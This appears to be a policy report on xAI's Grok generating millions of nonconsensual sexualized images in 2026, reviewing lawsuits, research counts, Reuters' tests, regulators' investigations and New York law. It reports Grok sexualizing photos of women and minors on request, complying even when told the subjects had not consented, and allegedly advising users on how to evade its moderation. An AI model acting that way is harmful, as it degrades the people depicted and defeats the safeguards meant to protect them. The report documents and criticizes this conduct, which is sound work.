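The fact that the images are fake is probably not a complete defense, because English courts have held that false information about someone can still be private. The data protection claim may depend on who decided how and why Grok used Asato's photograph. xAI can argue that the user did, while Asato can argue that xAI did, because it built the system that processed the photograph and chose how the system would handle such requests. There appears to have been no judgment by early December.

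### Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political influencer who has a child with Musk, brought the case with the closest link to New York. She sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, by CNN's Delouya and Gold, dates the filing to 14 January.

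St. Clair alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her fully dressed at 14 to show her in a bikini. Other images showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, as an adult in sexualized positions and in a bikini covered with swastikas, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. She says xAI failed to remove the images after she asked it to, publicly and privately. She also alleges that Grok promised to stop making them but produced many more, and that X retaliated by cutting off the income from her account. The retaliation claim is the most serious if true, because a weak filter would not explain the loss of her income.

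Two of her legal theories treat Grok as a dangerous product. One is defective design, which normally requires a plaintiff in New York to show that a safer design was feasible. xAI announced new limits on editing the day before she sued, which suggests that a safer design was feasible. Under the federal rules of evidence, she could not use those limits to prove that the earlier design was defective, but she could use them if xAI disputed that a safer design was possible.

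The other theory is public nuisance, which usually covers harm to the general public, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said in Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* that she chose it because victims want changes wherever people can use Grok, and it is hard to win an order to change a product through an ordinary lawsuit. xAI can object that Grok harmed particular people, and that many private injuries do not amount to a public one.

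### The dispute over Texas

Most of the litigation so far has been about which court should hear the case:

- January: St. Clair asks a New York state court for an order to stop Grok from making more such images of her. The company moves the case to federal court. The judge there refuses emergency relief but tells xAI to explain why she should not get an order, and asks why the case should not go to Texas, as Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).
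- April: St. Clair asks a federal court in Texas to dismiss a separate suit that xAI has brought against her there. She calls it "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*.
- July: The New York judge refuses to suspend the transfer of her case to Texas while she asks a federal appeals court to step in. The judge finds that she has not shown that her petition is likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).
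- August: xAI asks the Texas court to keep its own suit alive, as Law360 noted in *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

xAI's suit is a separate case for breach of contract, though reporters have called it a countersuit. The company says that St. Clair accepted its terms of service, which require lawsuits to be filed in Texas, and that she broke them by suing in New York. According to Ars Technica, xAI updated those terms the day after she gave notice that she planned to sue.

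If using a chatbot counts as accepting the company's terms, a victim who asks Grok to delete a picture might give up the right to sue near home. This seems harsh, since asking Grok is an obvious thing to try. xAI's best answer is that companies need predictable rules about where people can sue them, and that a court in Texas can still award damages. The US Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that judges should nearly always enforce a valid agreement on where to sue, so the main dispute is whether St. Clair made any agreement.

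In August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman in San José refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, to Texas. She held that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen made the terms conspicuous enough to form a contract, according to PPC Land. In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman called the design "clearly deficient, but in easily avoidable ways". xAI could therefore fix the problem fairly easily for future users.

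### The California class action

Four other people are suing xAI in San José, under pseudonyms, over altered pictures of themselves. They want to represent everyone in the same position. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* gives their accounts, which are unusually precise about dates:

| Plaintiff | Original photograph | What the plaintiff alleges |
|---|---|---|
| A South Carolina woman | Clothed, posted on X on 2 January | She found an altered version in public the next day |
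| "Ohio Doe" | Posted on X on 1 January | Grok posted at least six altered versions over the next two days |
| "New Jersey Doe", a man | Shirtless, posted on X on 4 January | He found two altered versions the next day |
| "South Carolina Roe" | Pictures of her as a minor | Her father used Grok to sexualize them; the results did not appear on X |

The first three reported the images to X. KQED did not report how quickly X responded, but any delay gives people more time to save copies. The original complaint, filed on 23 January, alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from demand for humiliating sexual images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

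In the fourth account, Roe learned on 26 February that police had arrested her father on charges related to child sexual abuse material. Without the arrest, she might never have known that Grok had depicted her. She is not alleged to use X, and nothing X did about public replies would have helped her.

These accounts are allegations, but xAI could check much of what the X users say against its own records of when each report arrived and when someone acted on it. The Council could request the same records for all reports, which would show how long X usually took to remove such images.

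The accounts can't establish how common the harm is, which would take counts and surveys. People can sue only if they know about a picture, and lawyers tend to choose plaintiffs with clear evidence. The accounts could make the typical case look worse than it is, because people with milder pictures may not bother to sue. They also leave out everyone in Roe's position whose relative or acquaintance was never caught. The evidence is also limited in time, because the three X users' images all predate the restrictions that began on 8 January.

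In July a judge in the class action let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The judge also rejected xAI's motion to overturn an order allowing the pseudonyms, KQED reported. On 28 September, the day Menin issued her subpoena, a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had argued that the three X users twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that the company had no screenshots of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes.

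### Is the company the maker or the host?

In the American lawsuits, xAI's liability may depend on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts something defamatory on X, for example, the victim can sue the user but generally not X, even if X ignored a request to remove the post.

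The protection does not cover the service's own content. The law counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so the same content can have more than one provider. A company that made part of an unlawful image may therefore lose its immunity for that image.

Suppose a user replies to a woman's holiday photograph and asks @grok to put her in a bikini. The woman or a friend took the original photograph, and the user chose her and the bikini. Grok produced the new picture, including a body nobody had photographed, and posted it from the company's own account.

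St. Clair argues that xAI itself created such pictures, according to The Verge. The company's own account posted them, which helps her because the company can hardly claim to be hosting another person's post. Her argument about X's failure to remove copies that users uploaded is weaker, because courts have long treated leaving up users' posts as a host's decision.

One argument for the company is that Grok is a tool and the user supplies the unlawful idea. Nobody would sue the maker of a photo editor because a customer used it to paste a face onto a nude body. The comparison is imperfect because that customer has to do the editing, while a Grok user only has to write a sentence. The company has a better argument when users defeat its safeguards. Miers, quoted in Reason, finds it hard to justify liability if a company has "implemented reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvents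 them". That argument would apply better to a disguised request in October than to a blunt one in early January, when Grok often obeyed such requests.

Goldman has suggested that courts could treat the model and the user as "co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Under the words "in whole or in part", a co-creator would probably not be immune. xAI's own conduct also fits the idea, since in July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The title of Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points to the irony, but the suit does not contradict xAI's defense. Winning it would not clear the company, because a user and a company can both be responsible for the same picture.

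*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) offers a comparison. It concerned a site that matched people looking for shared homes and made them answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, which the plaintiffs said broke housing law. A federal appeals court in California denied the site immunity for those questions because it had helped develop the allegedly unlawful content, but allowed immunity for whatever users typed into an open comments box.

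Grok's request box looks like the comments box, except that Roommates.com displayed what people typed without turning it into something new. Menu options that make a picture more sexual, such as those EFE said Grok offered Menin, look more like the questions. So does the "spicy mode" described in state attorneys general's November suits, which allege that the company built it to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

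No court appears to have decided the question for Grok's images. The nearest ruling came in February 2026, when Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas dismissed *Doe v. X Corp. et al* (Law360). The plaintiff sold pictures of himself on the subscription site OnlyFans, and someone else had posted them on X. O'Connor held that the law the man relied on did not cover his pictures and that section 230 barred his claims anyway, according to the extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). X had hosted the pictures but had not made or altered them, so the ruling does not settle cases in which Grok makes or alters an image.

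O'Connor is also the judge in xAI's contract suit against St. Clair, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. KQED noted that his 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock, and Goldman told the station that X's choice of district was "a form of judge shopping".

Lawyers who follow the subject expect companies to have a harder time defending generated content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* advises clients to keep hosting content separate from generating it, because section 230 may not protect a tool that transforms what users give it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity at the start of a case. A company that wins on immunity at that stage usually avoids handing over its internal records. If xAI loses that argument, St. Clair and the others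 would still have to prove that Grok was defective or that the company broke some other legal duty, but they could demand documents about its safeguards that Castillo Madrid did not give the Council.

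## Counts, repeated tests and official investigations of Grok's images

The people suing over Grok's images can describe the ones they found but can't say how many others exist. Researchers could estimate the number on X because the @grok account posted its images publicly. Nobody outside the company could do the same for the standalone app, where images stay private unless users share them.

### How many images Grok posted on X

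On 31 December 2025 Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests for similar pictures rose sharply. From that day to 8 January, @grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took these totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, for their New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

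The Times then used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, all from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. Staff checked a selection by hand. The Times concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualized images of women, or about 1.8 million if the same share held for all nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH classified 12,995 of the images, or 65%, as sexualized, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also identified 101 sexualized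 images of children.

To scale up these results, CCDH used a total of about 4.6 million images for the 11 days. Each image in the sample therefore stood for about 231 images on X:

- 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualized images
- 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualized images of children

Grok generated an estimated 190 sexualized images a minute on average, and one of a child every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

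*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users and had Google's Gemini model describe each one. He found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. He checked 100 images by hand and got similar shares, although a check that small could miss an error of several percentage points. He did not estimate a total for X and warned that his collection was not exhaustive.

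| Count | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None |

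The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed the account's images over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day, below the daily average of 200,000 that the Times's estimate implies.

The shares differ largely because the counts used different definitions. A man in swimming trunks would count for CCDH and Bouchaud but not for the Times. Bouchaud found that 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the images he collected. This is close to the Times's 41%, even though the two analyses used different AI models and covered almost entirely different dates.

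CCDH's definition is the broadest. Its count of 3 million would include a picture that a user requested of himself in swimwear as well as far more degrading images, so it is not a count of people whom Grok undressed.

### How accurate the counts are

Because CCDH's sample was large, the luck of the draw could have moved its estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction. Mistakes by the AI model that classified the images could matter more. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95% on this task, according to Red Hot Cyber. An F1 score combines two measures:

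- Precision is the share of the images the model flags that really are sexualized.
- Recall is the share of the sexualized images that the model flags.

A model with 91% precision and 99% recall has an F1 score of about 95%, but it flags too many images, so the true total would be closer to 2.8 million. A model with 99% precision and 91% recall has the same F1 score but flags too few, so the true total would be about 3.3 million.

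Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. The dispute is a weaker reason to doubt CCDH's figure because the Times and Bouchaud also found that such images made up a large part of what Grok was posting.

The Times compared Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison gives a sense of scale but is inexact, because Grok's total included many still pictures of people in swimwear.

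### Images of children

None of the researchers could know the age of anyone in a picture, so they relied on appearance. CCDH checked by hand every image that the model had identified as showing a child, to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. This guarded against counting adults as children, but it would have missed any children the model had classified as adults, so the estimate of 23,000 may well be too low.

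The estimate also comes from only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH separately estimated that Grok made 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, mostly in the style of Japanese animation.

CCDH's figure of 23,000 is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and it counts sexualized images, some of which may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Commentators have sometimes presented it as firmer than it is. Vergnolle (2026), for example, wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material.

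Gemini judged that 2% of Bouchaud's images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. That group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people who were fully dressed. When Bouchaud checked the group by hand, he found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the collection. CCDH's share was higher, at about 0.5%, probably in part because Bouchaud's collection ended just as the surge began and in part because CCDH used a broader definition.

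Almost 30% of the images of children that CCDH had found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Many others stayed available at separate web addresses after X had taken them down.

### What the counts reveal about consent

A picture alone does not show whether the person in it consented. Bouchaud got closer to an answer by also looking at the requests. Of the 50,000 posts he collected that mentioned @grok, 95% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person who called on Grok had not written the original post.

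This suggests that strangers made most of the requests, but it doesn't measure consent. Many of the 50,000 posts asked Grok a question, and Bouchaud could say only that at least a quarter asked for an image. The original poster may also have shared a picture of somebody else. His individual examples are more conclusive. Teenagers, most of them girls, had posted photographs of themselves with innocent requests, such as appearing as a ballerina, and other users then told Grok to sexualize them. Grok complied in every example he listed.

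The counts show that Grok posted millions of sexualized images, and the examples show that users made some of them without consent. Neither reliably shows how many of the images were made without consent.

### The fall in January

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that by then fewer than 10% of @grok's images showed people in minimal attire (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). X did not announce its block on revealing edits of real people until 14 January, so most of the fall came before the announcement. The timing better fits xAI's statement to Canada's privacy commissioner that it had begun to block such images through @grok on 8 January.

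The paywall may also have helped. Verified users made 22% of the images before it and almost all of them afterwards. Some people who had requested bikini pictures probably did not want to pay for them, and others may have lost interest as the trend passed.

These explanations are hard to separate because a count of finished images leaves out refusals. If Grok posts 50 sexualized images in a day, users might have made 50 requests or 5,000. A falling count is good for the people in the photographs, but we can't tell from it how often the filters block requests.

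Conger and colleagues reported that after the new rule was announced, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

### Reuters' repeated tests

To measure how often Grok refuses requests, nine Reuters reporters made requests and recorded every result after X announced its new restrictions. They published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The reporters, in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues, according to Gairola's *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (2026).

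The reporters warned Grok that the people in the photographs did not consent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* noted that Grok edited photographs even after they told it the subjects were victims of abuse. This design handles the problem of consent well, because the reporters could give Grok a clear reason to refuse without using a stranger's photograph.

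They ran two rounds. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary of the coverage, gives the totals:

| Round | Requests | Sexualized images | Share | Likely range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial test | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| Follow-up | 43 | 29 | 67% | 52% to 80% |

Grok may have improved between the rounds, but the ranges overlap and chance could explain the difference. The ranges would be wider if the reporters reused the same photographs or wording, because the attempts would not be independent. The reporters were also looking for failures, so their requests were not typical of users' requests. Still, Grok complied with 29 of 43 such requests, which fits poorly with xAI's description of the problem as an isolated lapse.

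Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. This may be the most useful result of the exercise, because it means stronger protection was already possible in early 2026. xAI could answer that its competitors' filters also block more harmless requests, but checking that would require a different test.

Reuters got these results from private conversations with Grok. Grok's public account was "no longer producing the same flood of sexualized imagery", according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. This agrees with AI Forensics' figures for mid-January. xAI had evidently done more about public images than about those that only the user could see.

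That is partly reasonable, since a public picture can humiliate someone in front of thousands of people. But a private picture becomes public as soon as the user posts it elsewhere. AI Forensics also examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders can generally see only conversations that users have shared, so this is probably weak evidence about ordinary use of the app.

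Results could also vary by account. Particle.news cited a finding by the Indian outlet MediaNama that X applied its limits unevenly even among paying subscribers. If that was still true in October, it would be another reason to find out which account Menin used.

The evidence from later in the year is less systematic. The researchers who told Wired in June that the filters had improved gave their impression rather than a failure rate, and Menin's demonstration did not include a count of attempts. In November, Oregon and Virginia alleged that Grok could still make sexualized images of people without their consent and advised users on how to get around its moderation, The Record reported. If the states kept full records of any tests behind that allegation, those records could provide better evidence about Grok in late 2026.

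### New York's attorney general and governor

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, joined 34 other attorneys general in writing to xAI on 26 January, according to MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026). They demanded to know how the company would:

- make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material
- eliminate the images that already existed
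- act against the users who had made them
- let X users control whether Grok could edit their content

The list comes from the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). X now partly meets the last demand with a setting that stops Grok from editing photographs that users upload themselves.

The letter was not a subpoena or a lawsuit, and xAI could give a weak answer without breaking the law. Most of the signing states had not announced a formal investigation and were relying on the "power of the pen and press", according to the legal commentary *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (2026). The North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images, though the coalition considered the measures insufficient.

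James does not appear to have opened a formal investigation of Grok or sued over it since. In November her office launched an AI unit whose subjects include online safety and data privacy (James, 2026, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*). Governor Kathy Hochul does not appear to have acted on Grok's images either, though New York law lets a governor direct the attorney general to inquire into matters of public safety.

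New York's law enforcement officials had, as far as the public knows, only written to the company, so the Council's questioning did not repeat work the state had already done.

### California and the states that sued

California acted earlier and more forcefully. On 14 January, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the first investigation by a US state, according to *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot* (Miller, 2026). Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it immediately stop creating and distributing the images. He also stated that the company's practices violated California's civil laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). That is a prosecutor's opinion, and only a court could issue a binding ruling.

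xAI did not immediately comment on the investigation. In a general defense of Grok posted on 14 January, Musk wrote that it makes images "only according to user requests" and would refuse to produce anything illegal, Claims Journal (2026) reported. It is true that users asked for the images, but the point about refusal fits the evidence badly. Bouchaud had already documented Grok sexualizing photographs of teenagers on request. Musk's promise was also narrower than it may sound, because many sexualized images are legal.

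The Record mentioned Bonta's investigation in November without reporting any result, and there is no sign of a court order against xAI from it.

Other governments went straight to court. On 24 March Baltimore sued xAI under the city's consumer protection law, arguing that the company had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). The lawsuit is a useful precedent for New York because Baltimore treated Grok's safety as a consumer issue without waiting for its state to act.

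Oregon and Virginia used the same kind of law in their November suits. Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards, including in X's January announcement, and seeks $2,500 for each willful violation, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, Associated Press, 2026). The total penalty depends heavily on what a judge counts as a violation. If each misled Virginian counted as one, the penalty would be $2.5 million for a thousand people and $2.5 billion for a million, but it could be trivial if the judge counted only the false statements themselves.

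Virginia also quotes Grok's published system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model. In it, the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and advised it that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. People often call adult women girls, so the instruction makes some sense for ordinary conversation, but it is much harder to defend when a user has uploaded a photograph of a real person who looks young.

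The company answered that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts and notifies the police. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly.

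Under the Act, Ofcom can demand information from the company and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers to withdraw from a site or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom also planned its own test. Its staff were to use Ofcom accounts and devices to examine X and Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have published the results, which could be valuable because a regulator can compare what its testers saw with records it obtains from the company.

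On 14 October, two days before Castillo Madrid testified in New York, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that staff had found a fault in X's age checks that let some unverified accounts see pornography under certain conditions. X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom noted that it was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so it is not a finding on Grok's images.

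Ofcom has made no finding on those images. If it believes X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It said it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom has said that its investigation does not include xAI, because the Act limits what the regulator can do about images that people make with a standalone chatbot, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The investigation may therefore not cover the private conversations that Reuters tested.

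### The European Commission and other authorities

The European Commission has a similar gap in its powers. Since 26 January it has been formally investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 8 January it had extended an order for X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. According to AI Forensics, the DSA did not cover Grok's own website and apps, so the company could comply on X while leaving the same capability available elsewhere.

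X's published risk assessment may be a problem for the company. AI Forensics noted that the assessment named generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok. The Commission can ask what X knew about the danger when it built Grok's image editing into the platform. In January, X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It has not announced a decision on Grok, and on 3 December Vergnolle was still describing the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce the law. The Commission's previous case against X took two years and ended in a €120 million fine in December 2025 for unrelated breaches, so a slow investigation would not be surprising.

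French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, before either regulator did. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, which stopped some of the harm faster than any investigation could but did not establish what the company did wrong.

Canada's privacy commissioner completed an investigation and rejected the companies' argument that consent was mainly the users' responsibility. Because the commissioner obtained answers from the companies, the investigation provides the most useful official account so far of how the safeguards worked, though only up to about June 2026.

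### How far this evidence applies to October 2026

The counts, Reuters' tests and the official investigations all point to a serious failure in early 2026, but the investigations are not fully independent evidence because prosecutors took much of theirs from the researchers and journalists. The North Carolina Department of Justice quoted the Times's count, and the Oregon and Virginia suits cite CCDH's. If CCDH's total was too high, so is the figure in those two suits.

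Counts of @grok's public posts in mid-January suggested that the company had fixed much of the problem, but Reuters reporters who prompted Grok privately soon afterwards still got sexualized images most of the time.

None of this work measured Grok as it was at the time of the hearing on 16 October. AI Forensics' last count dates from mid-January, Reuters published in early February, and Ofcom planned to finish its audit in March. The company released Image 2.0 in August.

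Repeating Reuters' 43 follow-up requests in the same kind of private conversation would be an easy way to test the current version of Grok. If it refused all 43, that would suggest a failure rate below about 7%, a large improvement on 67%. James's new unit would be well placed to run the test, since private researchers who try to defeat Grok's safeguards without permission risk losing their accounts.

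## What New York law covers and what the Council's bills would add

Suppose a stranger copies a photograph of a Queens teacher in a winter coat from X and asks @grok to show her lying on a bed in a bikini. Grok posts a realistic picture in reply, and the teacher never agreed to any of it. Five state and federal laws deal with fake sexual images or with large AI models, but on their wording none of them covers her picture:

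| Law | Who is liable | Covers the bikini picture? | Who enforces it | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Penal Law, section 245.15 | Anyone who shares an intimate image to cause harm | No | Police and district attorneys | 2019; fake images since November 2023 |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 52-b | Individuals who share one to harass; judges can also order websites to remove it | No | The person shown | 2019; AI images since 2024 |
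| New York Civil Rights Law, section 52-c | Anyone who shares a sexually explicit fake | No | The person shown | May 2021 |
| Federal Take It Down Act | Anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate image; platforms that fail to remove it | No | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission | May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models | No | The state attorney general | January 2027 |

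### New York's laws on intimate images

The state's criminal law applies to pictures that show an intimate part, defined as "the naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple", according to the New York State Senate's *Unlawful dissemination or publication of an intimate image*. A bikini covers all of these. The law also applies to pictures of someone engaging in sexual conduct with another person, but the teacher is alone on the bed.

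If the stranger had asked Grok for a nude picture instead, sharing it could be a crime punishable by up to 364 days in jail. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the stranger intended to harm the teacher emotionally, financially or physically, and knew or should have known that she did not consent. The law covers only sharing, so someone who made the picture in Grok's standalone app and kept it would not have broken it. SpaceXAI would be difficult to prosecute even if Grok posted the picture, because the company is unlikely to have intended to harm a teacher it had never heard of.

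In January 2026, X promised to stop people from generating pictures of real people in bikinis "where it's illegal". New York's intimate-image laws don't make such pictures of adults illegal, so the promise gave New Yorkers little protection. X's separate block on editing photographs was not limited to places where the pictures are illegal.

Section 52-b lets a person shown in a picture sue only if it shows exposed intimate parts or sexual conduct. The person can claim damages only from "an individual", which rules out SpaceXAI, but can also ask a judge to order a website to remove the picture permanently. The New York State Senate's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication* (2024) shows that lawmakers tried to reach websites in other states. If the picture shows a New York resident and can be viewed in New York, the state's courts have power over the website as far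 as the US Constitution and federal law allow.

The teacher might have another problem suing over a fake nude under section 52-b. She must have had a reasonable expectation that the image would remain private, which fits a stolen bedroom photograph better than a fake made from a public post. She could answer that lawmakers added AI images in 2024 and must have intended the change to have some effect. She would have to sue within three years of publication or one year of when she discovered the image or should have, whichever is later. The one-year rule would help someone who first learns of an image from the police.

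Section 52-c is closer to the problem because lawmakers wrote it for digital fakes. But it also requires nudity or sexual conduct, and it defines the victim as someone who appears to give "a performance they did not actually perform" (New York State Senate, *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication*). That wording suits a fake video better than a still picture. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the act on 30 November 2020 (legislative record, *New York*, 2020).

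New York City also has its own intimate-image law, section 10-180 of its Administrative Code, though it would not help the teacher. The Council passed it before the state had one, mainly to deal with former partners who share real pictures they received in confidence. Violators face up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and victims can sue them, according to a comparison of the city and state laws by the National Women's Law Center (2020).

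### The Take It Down Act and the RAISE Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also requires platforms such as X to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. These requirements took effect on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the surge on X.

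The federal removal duty uses much the same list of uncovered body parts as New York's criminal law, so X could leave the teacher's picture up without violating the duty. However, the federal definition also includes sexual fluids on an identifiable person's body. It might cover some of the degrading pictures in which Grok left people clothed, depending on whether a viewer would take the fluid for semen.

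A victim can't sue under the Act. If X ignored a valid request, she would have to complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which might not act. The duty also applies mainly to services where users share content with the public, and Grok's standalone app may not count as one.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It deals with catastrophes on the scale of dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. SpaceXAI is almost certainly large enough to be covered, but the harm from the teacher's picture is far below that scale. The Act is more relevant to the Council's original questions about rogue AI agents, and state officials will soon have more power than the Council to demand answers to them.

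The city's consumer protection law may already offer a better way to act against the company. It bans deceptive trade practices, much like the law Baltimore used against xAI. The city would need to show only that the company had misled consumers about how well it prevented pictures like the teacher's, not that the picture itself was illegal.

### Intro. 504 and elected officials

If the teacher ran for office, Nantasha Williams's bill, Intro. 504, would let her send SpaceXAI a notice, and Grok would then have to refuse requests for manipulated pictures of her. The bill applies whether or not a picture shows nudity, so it would cover a picture of Menin in a bikini and also one of her lying on a bed in her usual suit.

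It would leave out nearly everyone else, including the teacher, Ashley St. Clair, the plaintiffs in the California class action and all children. It also appears to exclude appointed officials such as the police commissioner. Someone who qualified would have to notify each company separately, and the protection would start only after the notice, too late for any image the person had already found.

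Williams has a reasonable argument for starting with officials, since a fake video of a candidate could mislead thousands of voters shortly before an election. But the risk of deception doesn't justify giving a council member more protection from sexualized pictures than her constituents get.

Extending the bill to all New Yorkers would also be complicated. Grok has to recognize Menin to refuse edits of her, which is feasible because her face is public and few people would be on the list. SpaceXAI would need a photograph of the teacher to compare with every upload. If a million New Yorkers signed up, the company would hold a database of their faces, which many of them would not want. A rule against sexualizing any real person would protect more people without requiring Grok to identify them.

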